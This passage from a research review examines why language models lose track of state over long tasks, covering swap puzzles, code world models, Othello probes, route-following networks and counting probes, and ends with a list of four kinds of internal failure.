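| 10 | 78% | 77% | 73% |
| 22 | about 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 30 | 34% | 34% | 39% |
| 50 | under 10% beyond this depth | 10% | 21% |

The rising rate fits better, which is expected because Guo and colleagues chose its two numbers to match these data. A statistical test also rejected a constant rate. But even with the rising rate, the curve never falls by more than about 2.4 percentage points per extra swap, and it has little plateau. By the same formula, GPT-4o would be 95% reliable only on puzzles of about two swaps.

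To see whether models lost track of the row, the team compared the arrangements each model wrote down with the arrangements its swaps really produced. They started from the true row and applied the model's own swaps, so a poor choice of swap doesn't count as an error here. They then divided the number of arrangements in both lists by the number in either list:

overlap = (arrangements in both lists) / (arrangements in at least one list).

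If a model makes 10 swaps and writes down 8 of the 10 resulting arrangements correctly, its list and the true list contain 12 different arrangements between them and share 8, so the overlap is 8/12, or 0.67. The table gives the overlap and the share of true arrangements that appeared in the model's account.

| Depth | Overlap | Share of true arrangements written down |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.83 | 89% |
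| 10 | 0.72 | 81% |
| 20 | 0.45 | 59% |
| 30 | 0.23 | 35% |
| 40 | 0.11 | 18% |
| 50 | 0.04 | 7% |

These figures are good evidence that the models' written accounts went wrong. They also raise a problem for the fitted error rate, which depends only on the step number. With such a rate, the first 20 steps of a long puzzle would be as reliable as the 20 steps of a short one. But if the models made about as many swaps as necessary, they got about 12 arrangements right in the 20-swap puzzles (59% of 20) and only 3 or 4 in the 50-swap puzzles (7% of 50), so they must have been less reliable from early on in the longer puzzles.

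Error may rise with depth partly because deeper puzzles also have more items. A row of 8 items has only 28 pairs, so it never needs more than 28 swaps. Every puzzle with a depth of 29 or more must therefore have 12 or 16 items. A model copying 16 items at each step has twice as many chances to misplace one as a model copying 8. Plotting accuracy separately for each row length would show how much of the rising error comes from the longer rows.

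The team also sorted the failed attempts by type. In 35%, the model mixed up the positions of items, and in 27% it applied a swap incorrectly. Both are failures to keep the row correct. In another 21% it stopped too early, in 11% it got stuck in a loop, and in 6% it made things up.

### The architectural explanation

Guo and colleagues attribute the decline to attention, which transformers use to read earlier text. A model working through the puzzle has to find the current arrangement in what it has already written, and they propose that this gets harder as the text grows because attention spreads over more of it. If they are right, further training or longer reasoning won't help much, and developers would do better to use an ordinary program for such problems.

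The researchers propose that the model is limited by how much it can read at each step, rather than by its total capacity. Under their assumptions, a single attention layer in a model the size of GPT-4o could distinguish about 2^18,425 states, far more than the roughly 2^44 ways to arrange 16 items. They say that rigorously linking this capacity calculation to the rising error remains an open problem.

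The direct measurements give the explanation only modest support. In five open models, attention became more spread out as the reasoning went on, and more spread went with lower accuracy (correlations between −0.68 and −0.74). But both also change with depth, so they would be correlated even if neither affected the other. The team estimates that the measured spread accounts for only about 11% of the rise in the error rate. The other 89% would have to come from the model attending less to the text that holds the current state, and the team didn't measure that.

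They also found that the horizon grows roughly with the square root of a network's width, which is how many numbers it uses to represent each token. The fit uses four open models, two of which have the same width. A formula based on the number of parameters fits at least as well, so the trend doesn't show that attention in particular limits the horizon. o3-mini also had a longer horizon than the larger o3, which suggests that training or reasoning style can matter as much as architecture.

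Guo and colleagues' evidence that training can't fix the problem comes from one model, Llama 3.1 8B. They trained it on 5,000 worked solutions of the shortest possible length, and its accuracy on puzzles deeper than 20 rose by 0.9 percentage points. This shows that a small amount of extra training barely helped a small model. Guo and colleagues acknowledge that a larger model trained on millions of examples might behave differently.

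The paper also attributes the failures to extended reasoning, but the puzzles that needed more reasoning were also harder. If length itself caused the failures, encouraging models to reason for longer should have lowered accuracy, but it raised accuracy slightly, by 0.6 to 1.2 points. Long solutions are clearly less reliable than short ones, but the experiments don't show that a model would do better on a hard puzzle by writing less.

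The advice to let models call a program that solves the puzzle is sound whatever causes their errors. When Guo and colleagues did this, accuracy on puzzles deeper than 20 rose from 17–42% to 76–94%. That comparison can't show which part of the work the models were getting wrong, because the program does all of it.

### Correct values but the wrong line

*Debugging Code World Models* (Rahmani, February 2026) points to a different fault. The paper tested a code world model, a language model trained to predict what happens inside a running Python program. The model writes the next line that the program will execute, then the values of the variables after that line, then the line after that.

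In the relevant test, the model had to give the final values of five variables after a program of 8 to 128 lines, each of which rearranged those values. In a three-variable version, if a, b and c hold 6, 7 and 8, the line "a, b, c = b, c, a" leaves them holding 7, 8 and 6.

The model did well on short programs but collapsed beyond 64 lines. Rahmani read the failed answers and found that the model had usually written a line that didn't come next in the program, which made every value after it wrong. When Rahmani supplied the correct line at each step, so that the model only had to work out the values, it got 90% of the 128-line programs right. That corresponds to an error rate of about 0.08% per line.

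So this model could update a small state very reliably, and its main fault was in producing the next command. The whole program was in the prompt, so the model only had to copy the next line, whereas Song and Cai's agent had to choose its commands. A model that copies the wrong line has lost track of its position in the program.

Whether that counts as losing the state depends on the definition. Rahmani defines a program's state as its variables together with its position in the code, as programmers usually do. By that definition, the model lost part of the state, its position in the code, while keeping the variables' values. Supplying the correct line restored its position. The result is therefore weaker evidence than it first seems against the idea that failures come from poor state tracking.

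The test also makes the variables easy to track. The model writes out all five values after every line, so it only has to look back one step. The result shows that a transformer can maintain a short written record through 128 updates without much drift, which is evidence against any general claim that such records must decay within 20 or 30 steps. It doesn't show what would happen with 16 variables, or if the model wrote down the values less often.

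The same model did much worse when the values were pieces of text. Rahmani chose 15 text-editing functions that the model applied correctly about 95% of the time, then nested them so that each worked on the output of the last. If its error rate had stayed constant, the model would have got about 79% of five-function problems right, but it got 25%. It had no trouble with functions of numbers, lists or true-or-false values nested to the same depth, although there were only ten problems of each kind.

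Rahmani thinks the cause is the way models divide text into tokens. The same characters can form different tokens depending on what surrounds them, so a model may not recognise a short string inside a longer one. Here the updates themselves were wrong, in programs only a few steps long. The same model can therefore fail in different ways depending on the kind of information it has to track.

### Looking up the right rule

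*The Illusion of Procedural Reasoning* (Samiei, Mansouri and Soleymani Baghshah, 2025) tests models on a task in which they don't choose the actions. The task uses finite-state machines, which are always in one of a fixed set of states and move between them by fixed rules, such as "from cat, on action red, go to desk". The prompt lists every rule. In each turn, the experimenter supplies an action and the model replies with the new state.

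They scored each reply in two ways. Turn accuracy measures whether the model correctly updated the state it last reported, even if that state was wrong, as in Sinha and colleagues' scoring of running sums. Task accuracy measures whether the model has been right on every turn so far. In smaller models, turn accuracy fell as the conversation went on, as it had with the running sums.

Samiei and colleagues then compared two machines with 80 rules each. One had 2 states and 40 actions, and the other had 40 states and 2 actions. Gemini 2.5 Flash was perfect over 50 turns on the 40-state machine but reached only about 50% on the 2-state one. They conclude that models had trouble finding the right rule among the 40 for each state, and that memory for the state wasn't the problem.

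That explanation is plausible but incomplete, because the two lists of rules are mirror images. In the 2-state machine, each state begins 40 rules but each action appears in only 2, so a model that looked for the action first would have two rules to choose from. The models may search by state because each rule begins with it. Or their memory may fail, so that they confuse the current state with an earlier one, which is easier when the whole conversation consists of the same two words.

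Neither machine tests how many facts a model can track at once. Each machine is in exactly one state at a time, so the model only has to remember one word, even when there are 40 possible states. Song and Cai's agent had to keep many facts correct at once. A model could easily pass the 40-state test and still fail to track ten objects.

The model failed completely when asked to apply two actions in one turn, even on a small machine with 4 states and 5 actions. Written reasoning largely fixed this, because the model could write down the state after the first action before applying the second.

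*WMIP* (Hou, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) found the same dependence on writing out the steps in 18 models. Each model received the scores of three people and a list of changes, and had to give one person's final score. In one example, Leo has 15 points, gets 2 from Carol, then loses 2 and then 3, which leaves him with 12. Claude Haiku 4.5 answered 28 when it had to reply with only a number, but answered correctly when it could write out the steps.

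The models averaged 84.9% accuracy on single sums, but 31.7% after three to seven changes when they had almost no room to write. On the same problems, accuracy rose to 88.0% when Hou and colleagues asked for written steps and allowed a longer answer. Without written steps, accuracy fell from 44.4% with 3 changes to 0.8% with 100.

Some of these failures come from the format. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 0 out of 60 under the strict limit because it began to explain its working and ran out of room. It scored 60 out of 60 when given more space. But with 100 changes, 326 of the 360 replies were single numbers that were wrong, so the format can't explain the failures on long lists.

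Hou and colleagues point out that a final answer can't show whether a model kept a running score. The full list stayed in view, so a model could wait for the question, pick out the changes to Leo's score and add them up in any order. They also asked for scores partway through the list. Accuracy was 53% after the first change to the person's score, 36% after the second and 30% after the third. The models weren't going directly to the final total, but this pattern fits either keeping a running score or working it out afterwards.

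### Separating the number of steps from the size of the state

In *Can You Follow Me?*, Yang and Ettinger (2023) described ten boxes and ten keys to ChatGPT, followed by steps such as opening box 3 and taking key 2. After the last step, ChatGPT had to state whether each box was open and whether it had each key, 20 facts in all. Each step changed two of these facts.

ChatGPT did worse as the number of steps grew, possibly because it had more updates to follow, or because the later situations were more complicated, with some boxes open and others closed. So Yang and Ettinger repeated the test, replacing the early steps with a description of the situation those steps would have produced. The final situations were just as complicated, but ChatGPT had fewer updates to follow. The table shows how often it got all 20 facts right.

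| Names for the facts | Worked examples given | All steps | Early steps skipped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary words | 2 | 22% | 46% |
| Ordinary words | 5 | 36% | 60% |
| Random characters | 2 | 19% | 48% |
| Random characters | 5 | 52% | 54% |

Skipping steps helped a great deal in three of the four versions and made almost no difference in the fourth. With 50 problems per version, the three large gains are unlikely to be luck, so the complexity of the situation can't be the whole explanation. The gains don't show why extra steps do harm, because skipping steps both shortens the text and removes any mistakes ChatGPT would have made in the early steps.

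Most of the growth in errors came from facts that should have stayed the same. ChatGPT carried earlier mistakes forward and also changed facts that no step had mentioned. Hou and colleagues saw something similar in much newer models. In some of their problems, none of the changes affected the person asked about, so the correct answer was that person's starting score. Nine of the models gave 95 single-number answers to these problems, and 86 were wrong.

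ChatGPT's results are too old to show what current models can do, but the method would suit Song and Cai's environments. An experimenter could start the agent a few actions from the end of a size-20 puzzle and give it a correct record of the puzzle's state. If the agent still failed, the size of the state would be the likely cause. If it succeeded, the failures on full puzzles would probably come from errors that build up over many updates.

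### Why the studies disagree

The studies measured different things and gave the models different jobs.

| Task | What the model tracks | Who chooses each operation | Main fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moving objects between rooms | 5 to 40 rooms, containers and items | The model | The record usually fails before the first illegal action |
| Sorting by swaps | The order of 8 to 16 items | The model | Items end up in the wrong places in the model's account |
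| Running a program | Five values and a place in the code | The program, which the model copies | The model copies the wrong line |
| Following a state machine | One word | The experimenter | The model applies the wrong rule or starts from the wrong state |
| Boxes and keys | 20 true-or-false facts | The experimenter | Facts change that should stay the same |

Much of the disagreement comes from how strictly each team judges the record. A team that requires a perfect record will find that it fails earlier than a team that allows half of it to be wrong. In one version of Yang and Ettinger's test, ChatGPT got 92% of individual facts right but got all 20 right only 22% of the time. That record is in good condition by Song and Cai's rule, since it is far above 50% accurate. But most such records would have failed by Guo and colleagues' rule, because an arrangement with two items in the wrong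 places doesn't match.

The teams also distinguish errors of state from errors of action differently. When Rahmani's model copies line 40 instead of line 39, the team counts this as a wrong command. If Song and Cai's agent forgot which goal it had already completed and repeated it, it would also have lost its place in a sequence, but they could count the slip as an error in the record.

The amount of information a model has to track also matters. Rahmani's model rewrote five values at every step, whereas Song and Cai's Updater had to decide which facts to add to or delete from a much longer record. It's not surprising that Rahmani's model was weakest at copying the next line and the Updater at updating the record. A single model's main fault can also change with the task, as o4-mini's did between Pushkin and Abbé's two puzzles.

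Experiments that supply part of the answer are more informative than comparisons of failure times. When Rahmani supplied the correct operations, accuracy recovered. Su and colleagues supplied the correct position in the Tower of Hanoi, and the collapse remained. Both results suggest that the models struggled to produce the next operation, at least on those tasks. In *MAGMA-Bench*, a correct record did help, which suggests that the models struggled to keep the record there.

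No study in this group supplied a correct record and correct actions in turn on the same task. Song and Cai's agent already separates the two jobs, so the experiment would be easy to run. The agent could be tested at sizes 10, 14 and 20 unaided, then with a correct record given to the Planner, and then with correct actions given to the Updater. If the correct record restored success at size 20, the unaided agent would be failing because it couldn't keep the record. If the agent still failed with a correct record, the Planner would be failing too. And if the Updater kept an accurate record whenever the actions were correct, the Planner's bad choices would probably be what caused the Updater's errors, even though errors appeared in the record first.

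## What networks hold inside when they succeed and when they fail

A model's written record may not match its activations, so several teams have looked for the problem's state in the activations, mostly in small networks trained on a single game or puzzle.

### Reading a state and changing it

At each layer, a network represents each token as a list of numbers, h. Researchers can train a linear probe to find out whether h contains the state of one square on a game board. The probe multiplies h by a table of weights W, which has one row for each possible state ("empty", "black" or "white"), and picks the state with the highest score. Researchers adjust W using games whose positions they know, then test the probe on new games.

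A complex probe might compute the board state itself from traces of the moves, so researchers train the same probe on a network with random parameters. If it does almost as well there, the trained network probably isn't doing much to represent the board.

Even an accurate probe shows only that the information is present. To test whether the network uses it, researchers can change h until the probe reports a different state, let the network finish its calculation, and check whether the output fits the altered state. Another method, activation patching, copies activations from one run into another. *(How) Do Language Models Track State?* uses pairs of inputs with different correct answers and calculates

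share restored = (D_patched − D_second) / (D_first − D_second),

where D is how strongly the network prefers the first input's answer to the second's. Suppose D is 4 on the first input and −4 on the second. If copying some activations from the first run into the second raises D to 2, the share restored is 6/8, or 75%, so those activations carry much of what separates the two answers.

### The board inside an Othello network

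In Othello, two players take turns placing discs on an 8-by-8 board. Each move must trap a line of the opponent's discs, which then change colour. A disc can change colour many times, so a list of the squares played doesn't directly show which player holds each square.

In *Emergent World Representations* (2022), Li, Hopkins and colleagues trained a small network, Othello-GPT, on 20 million Othello games made up of random legal moves. The training data listed only the squares played, not the board or the rules. On new games, the move the network rated highest was illegal 0.01% of the time. Memorised games can't explain this, because the error rate was still only 0.02% when the team chose one of the four possible opening moves and removed every game that began with it from the training data.

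Linear probes got over 20% of squares wrong, not much better than probes on an untrained network. A two-layer probe got only 1.7% wrong at the best layer, compared with about 26% on the untrained network. *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg, 2023) then reported a linear probe that was 99.6% accurate. It predicted whether a disc belonged to the player about to move or to the opponent, instead of whether it was black or white. A probe can therefore fail because the researchers described the state differently from how the network encodes it.

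Both teams also edited the activations to flip discs, then compared the network's top moves with the legal moves on the altered board. They found an average of about 0.1 mismatches per position, compared with 2.7 when they left the activations alone. Li and colleagues found that the edits worked even for boards that no legal game can reach. The network must be using something very like a board to choose its moves.

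Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, found similar results in seven language models trained on Othello, including versions of Mistral, LLaMA-2 and Qwen2.5. They used an unsupervised method to recover the board layout with up to 99% accuracy, and found that the models had learned similar board features.

*Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025) summarises the usual account, in which the network first updates its internal board and then uses it to find legal moves. But the network may update the board with many local rules. One such rule is that if A4 has been played and B4 and C4 are occupied, the discs next to A4 on that row probably belong to the opponent. Some rules are often wrong, and later layers correct the errors. *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (Vafa, Chang and colleagues, 2025) cites work describing this as a "bag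 of heuristics" rather than a coherent world model.

The contrast may be too strong. Nanda and colleagues point out that Othello-GPT can't update the board one move at a time, because it has eight layers and a game can last 60 moves. It has to work on many moves in parallel, and even a sound parallel method might look like a mass of local checks. If those checks fail on unusual arrangements of discs, errors should be scattered across games instead of appearing suddenly at a particular game length.

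The Othello network also shows why a drop in probe accuracy needn't mean that a model is about to fail. From about move 30, the network often computed all the legal moves at an earlier layer than it computed the complete board, and late in the game the probes became less accurate. Nanda and colleagues couldn't tell whether the network had trouble computing the board or no longer needed all of it. Editing its internal representation of the board still changed its moves in late positions, so the network was using that representation at least to some extent.

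### Good routes from an incoherent map

A network can also choose legal moves without any record of the state of the game. Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, give the example of a game in which players drop discs into seven columns, each with room for 1,000, until the board is full. A program that picks columns at random uses no information about the board, but its next move is legal in more than 99% of positions.

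They therefore propose two tests that check moves further ahead. The compression test takes two sequences of moves that lead to the same state and checks whether the model allows the same continuations after both. The distinction test takes two sequences that lead to different states and checks whether the model identifies continuations that are legal after one but not the other.

To try these out, the team trained transformers on turn-by-turn directions between 4,580 intersections in Manhattan. One network learned from the shortest routes between pairs of points, another from the shortest routes on maps with randomly altered distances, and a third from random routes.

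| Training routes | Next turn legal | Probe accuracy for current intersection | Compression score | Distinction score (recall) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest | about 100% | 91% | 10% | 20% |
| Shortest, altered distances | about 100% | 92% | 5% | 24% |
| Random | about 100% | 99% | 50% | 100% |

The first network found the true shortest route for 97% of new pairs of points. Both this result and the probe suggested that it had learned the map. But it usually treated two routes to the same place as if they led to different places, and it missed most of the differences between places.

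The compression test is harsh because a pair of routes scores zero if the model allows even one continuation after the first that it doesn't allow after the second. A network with a few small errors in its map could therefore score badly. To check whether random errors could explain the results, Vafa and colleagues reconstructed one map from the third network's routes and another from correct routes with random errors added at the same rate. The second map was much closer to the real Manhattan than the network's, which had streets running in impossible directions and passing over other streets.

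The team then forced the networks to take detours. At each step, with a fixed probability, they replaced the network's chosen turn with a random legal one. The table shows the share of routes that still reached the destination legally.

| Training routes | No detours | 1% per step | 10% | 50% | 75% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest | 99% | 69% | 8% | 0% | 0% |
| Random | 99% | 99% | 100% | 97% | 74% |

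The shortest routes in the training data averaged about 38 turns. If the test routes were about as long, and each step had a 1% chance of a forced turn, about 32% of the routes would contain at least one. Success fell by 30 percentage points, so a single forced turn was usually enough to make a route fail.

The first network's success therefore roughly follows the smooth exponential decline that a constant chance of a fatal detour at each step would produce. The network with the better map held steady and then dropped. Utsho and colleagues' account of pattern matching would suggest the reverse. However, five detour rates are too few to show exactly how steep the second network's drop is.

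The tests also revealed a difference between two Othello networks that had looked similar on legal moves and probes. The network trained on random games passed both tests and handled forced moves, while the one trained on championship games did badly on both tests and failed as soon as the team introduced forced moves. Random games probably help because they include positions that good players avoid.

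### Accurate orbits and wrong physics

In 2025, Vafa and colleagues tested whether a network that predicts planets' positions has learned Newton's laws. They trained a transformer on 10 million simulated sequences of orbits, and its predictions were almost perfect (R² above 0.9999). They then trained it further to predict the force on each planet, and searched for a formula that matched its answers.

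Under Newton's law, the force between two masses m₁ and m₂ at a distance r is proportional to m₁m₂/r². The network's answers implied a different law for each of five samples of solar systems. One was cos(cos(2.19m₁)), which doesn't depend on distance. A comparison model that received the true masses, positions and velocities recovered the correct law every time.

This is good evidence that a network can predict accurately without representing the underlying physics, but weaker evidence that the network's internal state is incoherent. The simulation left out the planets' pull on each other, so a network could predict every orbit from its geometry, as Kepler did before Newton, without representing force.

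The same study also varied the size of a problem in which a network read sequences of left, right and stay moves along a line with two to five positions. The team then gave each position a random label, trained the network on a few labelled sequences, and checked whether it gave the same label to other sequences ending in the same place. Scores fell as the number of positions rose, and with five positions the transformer scored 0.48, where 1 is perfect and 0 is uninformative. The network's top move was always legal, but "stay" is legal everywhere, so a network could get a perfect score for legal moves without tracking its position.

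### Two ways to track a shuffle

The networks in *(How) Do Language Models Track State?* had to track objects through a series of shuffles and give the new order after each one. The researchers found two methods that the networks used to do this. Probes and patching showed no sign of the simplest method, which would apply one shuffle per layer and so limit a 12-layer network to about 12 shuffles.

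The first, the associative algorithm, combines neighbouring shuffles. Its first layer combines pairs, the next combines pairs of pairs, and so on, so l layers can handle 2^l shuffles. Seven layers are enough for 100 shuffles, because 2⁷ is 128. This works because how the shuffles are grouped doesn't change the result, as long as they stay in order.

The second method starts by calculating parity, which is whether the current order takes an even or an odd number of swaps to produce. A network can do this in a few layers, however long the sequence. Knowing the parity rules out half the possible orders, and the network then uses a less reliable version of the first method to choose among the rest.

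Both kinds of network were almost perfect up to roughly 100 shuffles, the length of their training sequences, and then their accuracy dropped steeply. Most experiments used a 12-layer model, which in principle has enough layers for 4,096 shuffles, so the number of layers doesn't explain the limit.

Wrong answers distinguish the two methods better than the drop in accuracy does. Networks that use the first method begin to get parity and the full order wrong at the same length, while those that use the second still get parity right at lengths where they get the full order wrong. Five objects have 120 possible orders, half of them with each parity, so a network that got only parity right would guess the correct order one time in 60 instead of one in 120. A tester who looked only at accuracy would hardly notice that difference.

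These results show that a network can have an orderly method for tracking a state and still fail suddenly on longer problems. Networks using the first method generally coped with longer sequences, but which method a network learned could depend only on the order of its training data. The researchers caution that the patterns they found are necessary signs of each method but don't prove that a network uses it. They also note that their networks were trained specifically on shuffles, so ordinary language models may track states in other ways.

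### Hard puzzles solved and easy ones failed

Training data can make a network fail on easy problems as well as long ones. In *How a Simple Puzzle Reveals the Jagged Edge of AI's Abilities*, Bhatia (2026) trained a small network on a million solutions to the 15 puzzle, in which the player slides numbered tiles around a 4-by-4 grid until they are in order. Given the starting grid, the network predicted the moves one at a time. It solved 99.9% of new, randomly scrambled puzzles.

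But the network failed when the starting grid was one move from the solution. It made a few moves and then tried to slide a tile that couldn't move. It did the same with a grid that was already solved. It gave its first mistakes a probability of over 97%, so it wasn't close to choosing the right move.

Only about one random grid in three million is within 20 moves of the solution, so a million training puzzles would probably include none. The network is therefore less accurate on puzzles that need few moves, and a tester who assumed these were the easiest would start with the ones it solves least often.

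But the network had often seen grids one move from the solution, because every training solution includes one just before its last move. It could finish the puzzle when it reached such a grid through its own moves, but not when it started there. The compression test detects this kind of inconsistency, where the network makes different moves after two sequences that lead to the same grid. Bhatia tested the network's outputs, not its activations, so we don't know whether it represented the unfamiliar starting grid incorrectly or represented it correctly and still produced the wrong move.

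### Getting stuck near wrong answers

Some reasoning networks repeatedly update a list of internal numbers until it stops changing, then turn it into an answer without writing out their steps. Lai, Bao and colleagues (2026), in *Fractal basins trap latent reasoning*, studied several such networks on Sudoku, mazes, arithmetic puzzles and visual puzzles. They started each network from many slightly different internal states and counted the updates it needed to settle.

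On easy problems, the network took similar times to settle from similar starting states, but on hard ones, a tiny change in the starting state could make it take far longer. A map of the settling times for hard problems had fractal boundaries. The slow runs stayed near answers that were almost right, such as a Sudoku grid with a repeated digit or a dead end in a maze, before reaching the solution. The researchers call this transient chaos because the network is highly sensitive to its starting state for a while but eventually settles.

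The link between difficulty and the complexity of the boundaries may come partly from how difficulty was measured. The measure was the average number of updates before a run settles, and the complexity of the boundaries also depends on the number of updates. If every run settles within three updates, there are only three possible times to map, so the map can't be very complicated.

Chaos accompanied success rather than failure when the team trained a small network to solve sets of equations. Early in training, the network settled smoothly on wrong answers. Its behaviour became chaotic when it began to solve the equations, because it could now leave a wrong answer and keep going.

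The study is about slowness, not loss of accuracy, but a limit on the number of updates would make slow networks less accurate. Suppose a network has 100 updates, and the chance that it is still unsettled after t updates is exp(−t/τ), where τ is the average settling time. If τ doubles with each level of difficulty, from 25 to 400, the network settles in time on 98%, 86%, 63%, 39% and 22% of runs. The success rate declines gradually, even though each run either reaches the answer or gets stuck.

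### Following a count past the breaking point

The most direct way to connect a collapse with the network's internal state is to keep probing as the problem gets longer. Dai and Fan (2026), in *A minimal probe of task modeling in language models*, did this by giving models a row of identical items, such as the letter "a" repeated with commas in between, and asking how many there were.

All 205 models failed once there were enough items to count. The typical model counted correctly up to a limit of about 50 items, and the best up to 627. Accuracy usually fell from above 80% to below 20% as the number of items grew by about a tenth of the model's limit, or about five items for the typical model. If the chance of error were the same for every item, the number of items would have to grow about sevenfold for accuracy to fall that far.

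Dai and Fan then trained linear probes on six open models with 20 to 120 billion parameters. Within the range where the models could count, probes in the early layers gave the exact number 69% to 96% of the time. Probes in the last layer were 20 to 50 percentage points less accurate. The models still mostly answered correctly, so these probes missed some of the information the models used.

Past the breaking point, no probe gave the exact count. In five of the six models, the reading from the early layers still rose by 0.3 to 0.5 for each extra item, but in the sixth it hardly rose. In all six, the reading from the last layer fell as the true count rose. The researchers conclude that the early layers still represent the approximate amount, but the later layers no longer turn it into a correct answer.

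This is the closest match in these studies between a sudden failure and an internal change, but the early-layer result has a simpler explanation. When every item is the same, the count is roughly proportional to the length of the text. The early-layer probes may only be detecting that length, which would keep rising whether or not the model was counting. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg's definition of a world model excludes anything this easy to read from the input.

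The reversal in the last layer is also hard to interpret, because Dai and Fan trained these probes on short sequences and applied them to longer ones. If the network represents large counts differently, the probes can give wrong counts even though the information is still there. *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (2026) found a similar problem over the course of a model's training, where a probe trained at the start lost more accuracy than probes retrained at each stage.

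Interventions give better evidence that the models use an internal count. When Dai and Fan replaced the activations for the last few items with those from another sequence, the other sequence's count carried over. The same edit worked on an object-tracking task. But changing the number that the probe read at the final token had almost no effect on the answer, so the network wasn't using the count the probe had found there.

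Some wrong answers suggest that only part of the count was lost. Past its breaking point, 32 of Gemini 3.7 Flash's 47 errors were exactly 100 too low, and the last digit of its answers was correct throughout the test. Asking for the answer in words didn't remove these errors, so they don't come from writing the final number in digits. They could still come from the reasoning the model writes before it answers.

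A network's internal state can stay accurate as a text gets longer. *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers* (2026) trained probes to identify the most recent unclosed bracket. The probes were nearly 100% accurate for most of the sequence and 97.1% accurate at the end. But a linear probe for the number of open brackets did poorly throughout, so the network represented that count much less clearly.

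### Four kinds of internal failure

The state inside a network could be involved in a failure in four ways. Probes and interventions together can distinguish them.

| What has gone wrong | What a suitable probe finds on failed attempts | What an intervention shows |
|---|---|---|
| The network never encoded the state | No state, and none on successful attempts either | There is no state to change |
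| It encoded the state but doesn't use it | The correct state | Changing the state doesn't affect the answer |
| The state decays | A state that gets less accurate as the problem grows | Restoring the correct state fixes the answer |
| The state is sound but the output is faulty | The correct state | Changing the state does affect the answer |

*Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?* gives the best example of a missing state. The researchers described seven boxes and some changes to their contents, then asked CodeLlama-13B what was in one of them. Probes for whether an object was in the box it was asked about were nearly 90% accurate (chance was 50%), but probes for the location of every object were less than 30% accurate for objects the text had mentioned (chance was about 12%). The model had encoded the facts it needed to answer the question, but not the full state of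 the boxes.

This method produces errors. When the text says that someone removes an object from a box, the model marks that object to be left out of its answer, whichever box the question is about. The researchers predicted several kinds of mistake from this and then observed them. Weakening the mark fixed some of these mistakes. More changes to the boxes would create more chances for such errors, without the breakdown of any complete representation of the boxes' contents.

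A model that works this way might also decline gradually on more complex stories. *Entity tracking emerges in sub-billion parameter language models and exceeds human performance* (Drożdż and Heilbron, 2026) tested whether models and people could tell where one object ended up in stories with one to four objects. Small models became less accurate as the stories became more complex, with a drop of 18 percentage points for a model with 1 billion parameters and 7 points for one with 13 billion. Two models with about 70 billion parameters stayed near perfect. People's accuracy also fell, from 87% to 65%, on a slightly easier range of stories. The experiment didn't use probes, and each question concerned only one object, so the larger models' success doesn't show that they represented the whole scene. The stories also had too few objects to show how those models would eventually fail.

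A probe's failure to find a state never proves that the state is absent. *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures* (2026) cites an experiment by Nadaf that tested 72 combinations of task and model. In five of them, researchers could steer the output with an internal representation even though three methods had failed to read the answer from the activations.

Dai and Fan's unused count at the final token clearly belongs to the second kind, though only at that one place in the network. The taxi networks are a less clear case. A probe could find the current intersection over 90% of the time, but the networks trained on shortest routes didn't treat routes to the same place alike. They may have used the location for some turns but not others.

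The evidence for decay inside a network is weaker than the evidence from written records. Li and colleagues found that their probes read an Othello square best when it had been in the same state for some time, but not too long, which suggests some forgetting. Dai and Fan's last-layer readings got worse just where the models began to fail, but the old probes may explain some of that decline. Neither study restored the correct state in failed attempts to test whether this would correct the answers.

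The hardest case to establish is a correct internal state behind a wrong output, because the probe has to find information that the output doesn't already show. *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* tested six models on tracking a variable's value through Python programs. When a model gave a wrong value, a probe still found the right one 5.8 to 9.3 times as often as a random choice among the values in the program. But in 29% to 41% of cases, the value it found was the model's second choice, and the probe never did better than the model's ranking of possible answers. The models still had some of the right information when they failed, but it was already reflected in their output scores, where a wrong value ranked higher.

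Rahmani's code model comes closer to having a correct internal state but a wrong output, because it could update five variables reliably but copied the wrong line of the program. This evidence comes from what the model wrote, so researchers would have to probe its activations to find out whether they still represented the correct position in the program.
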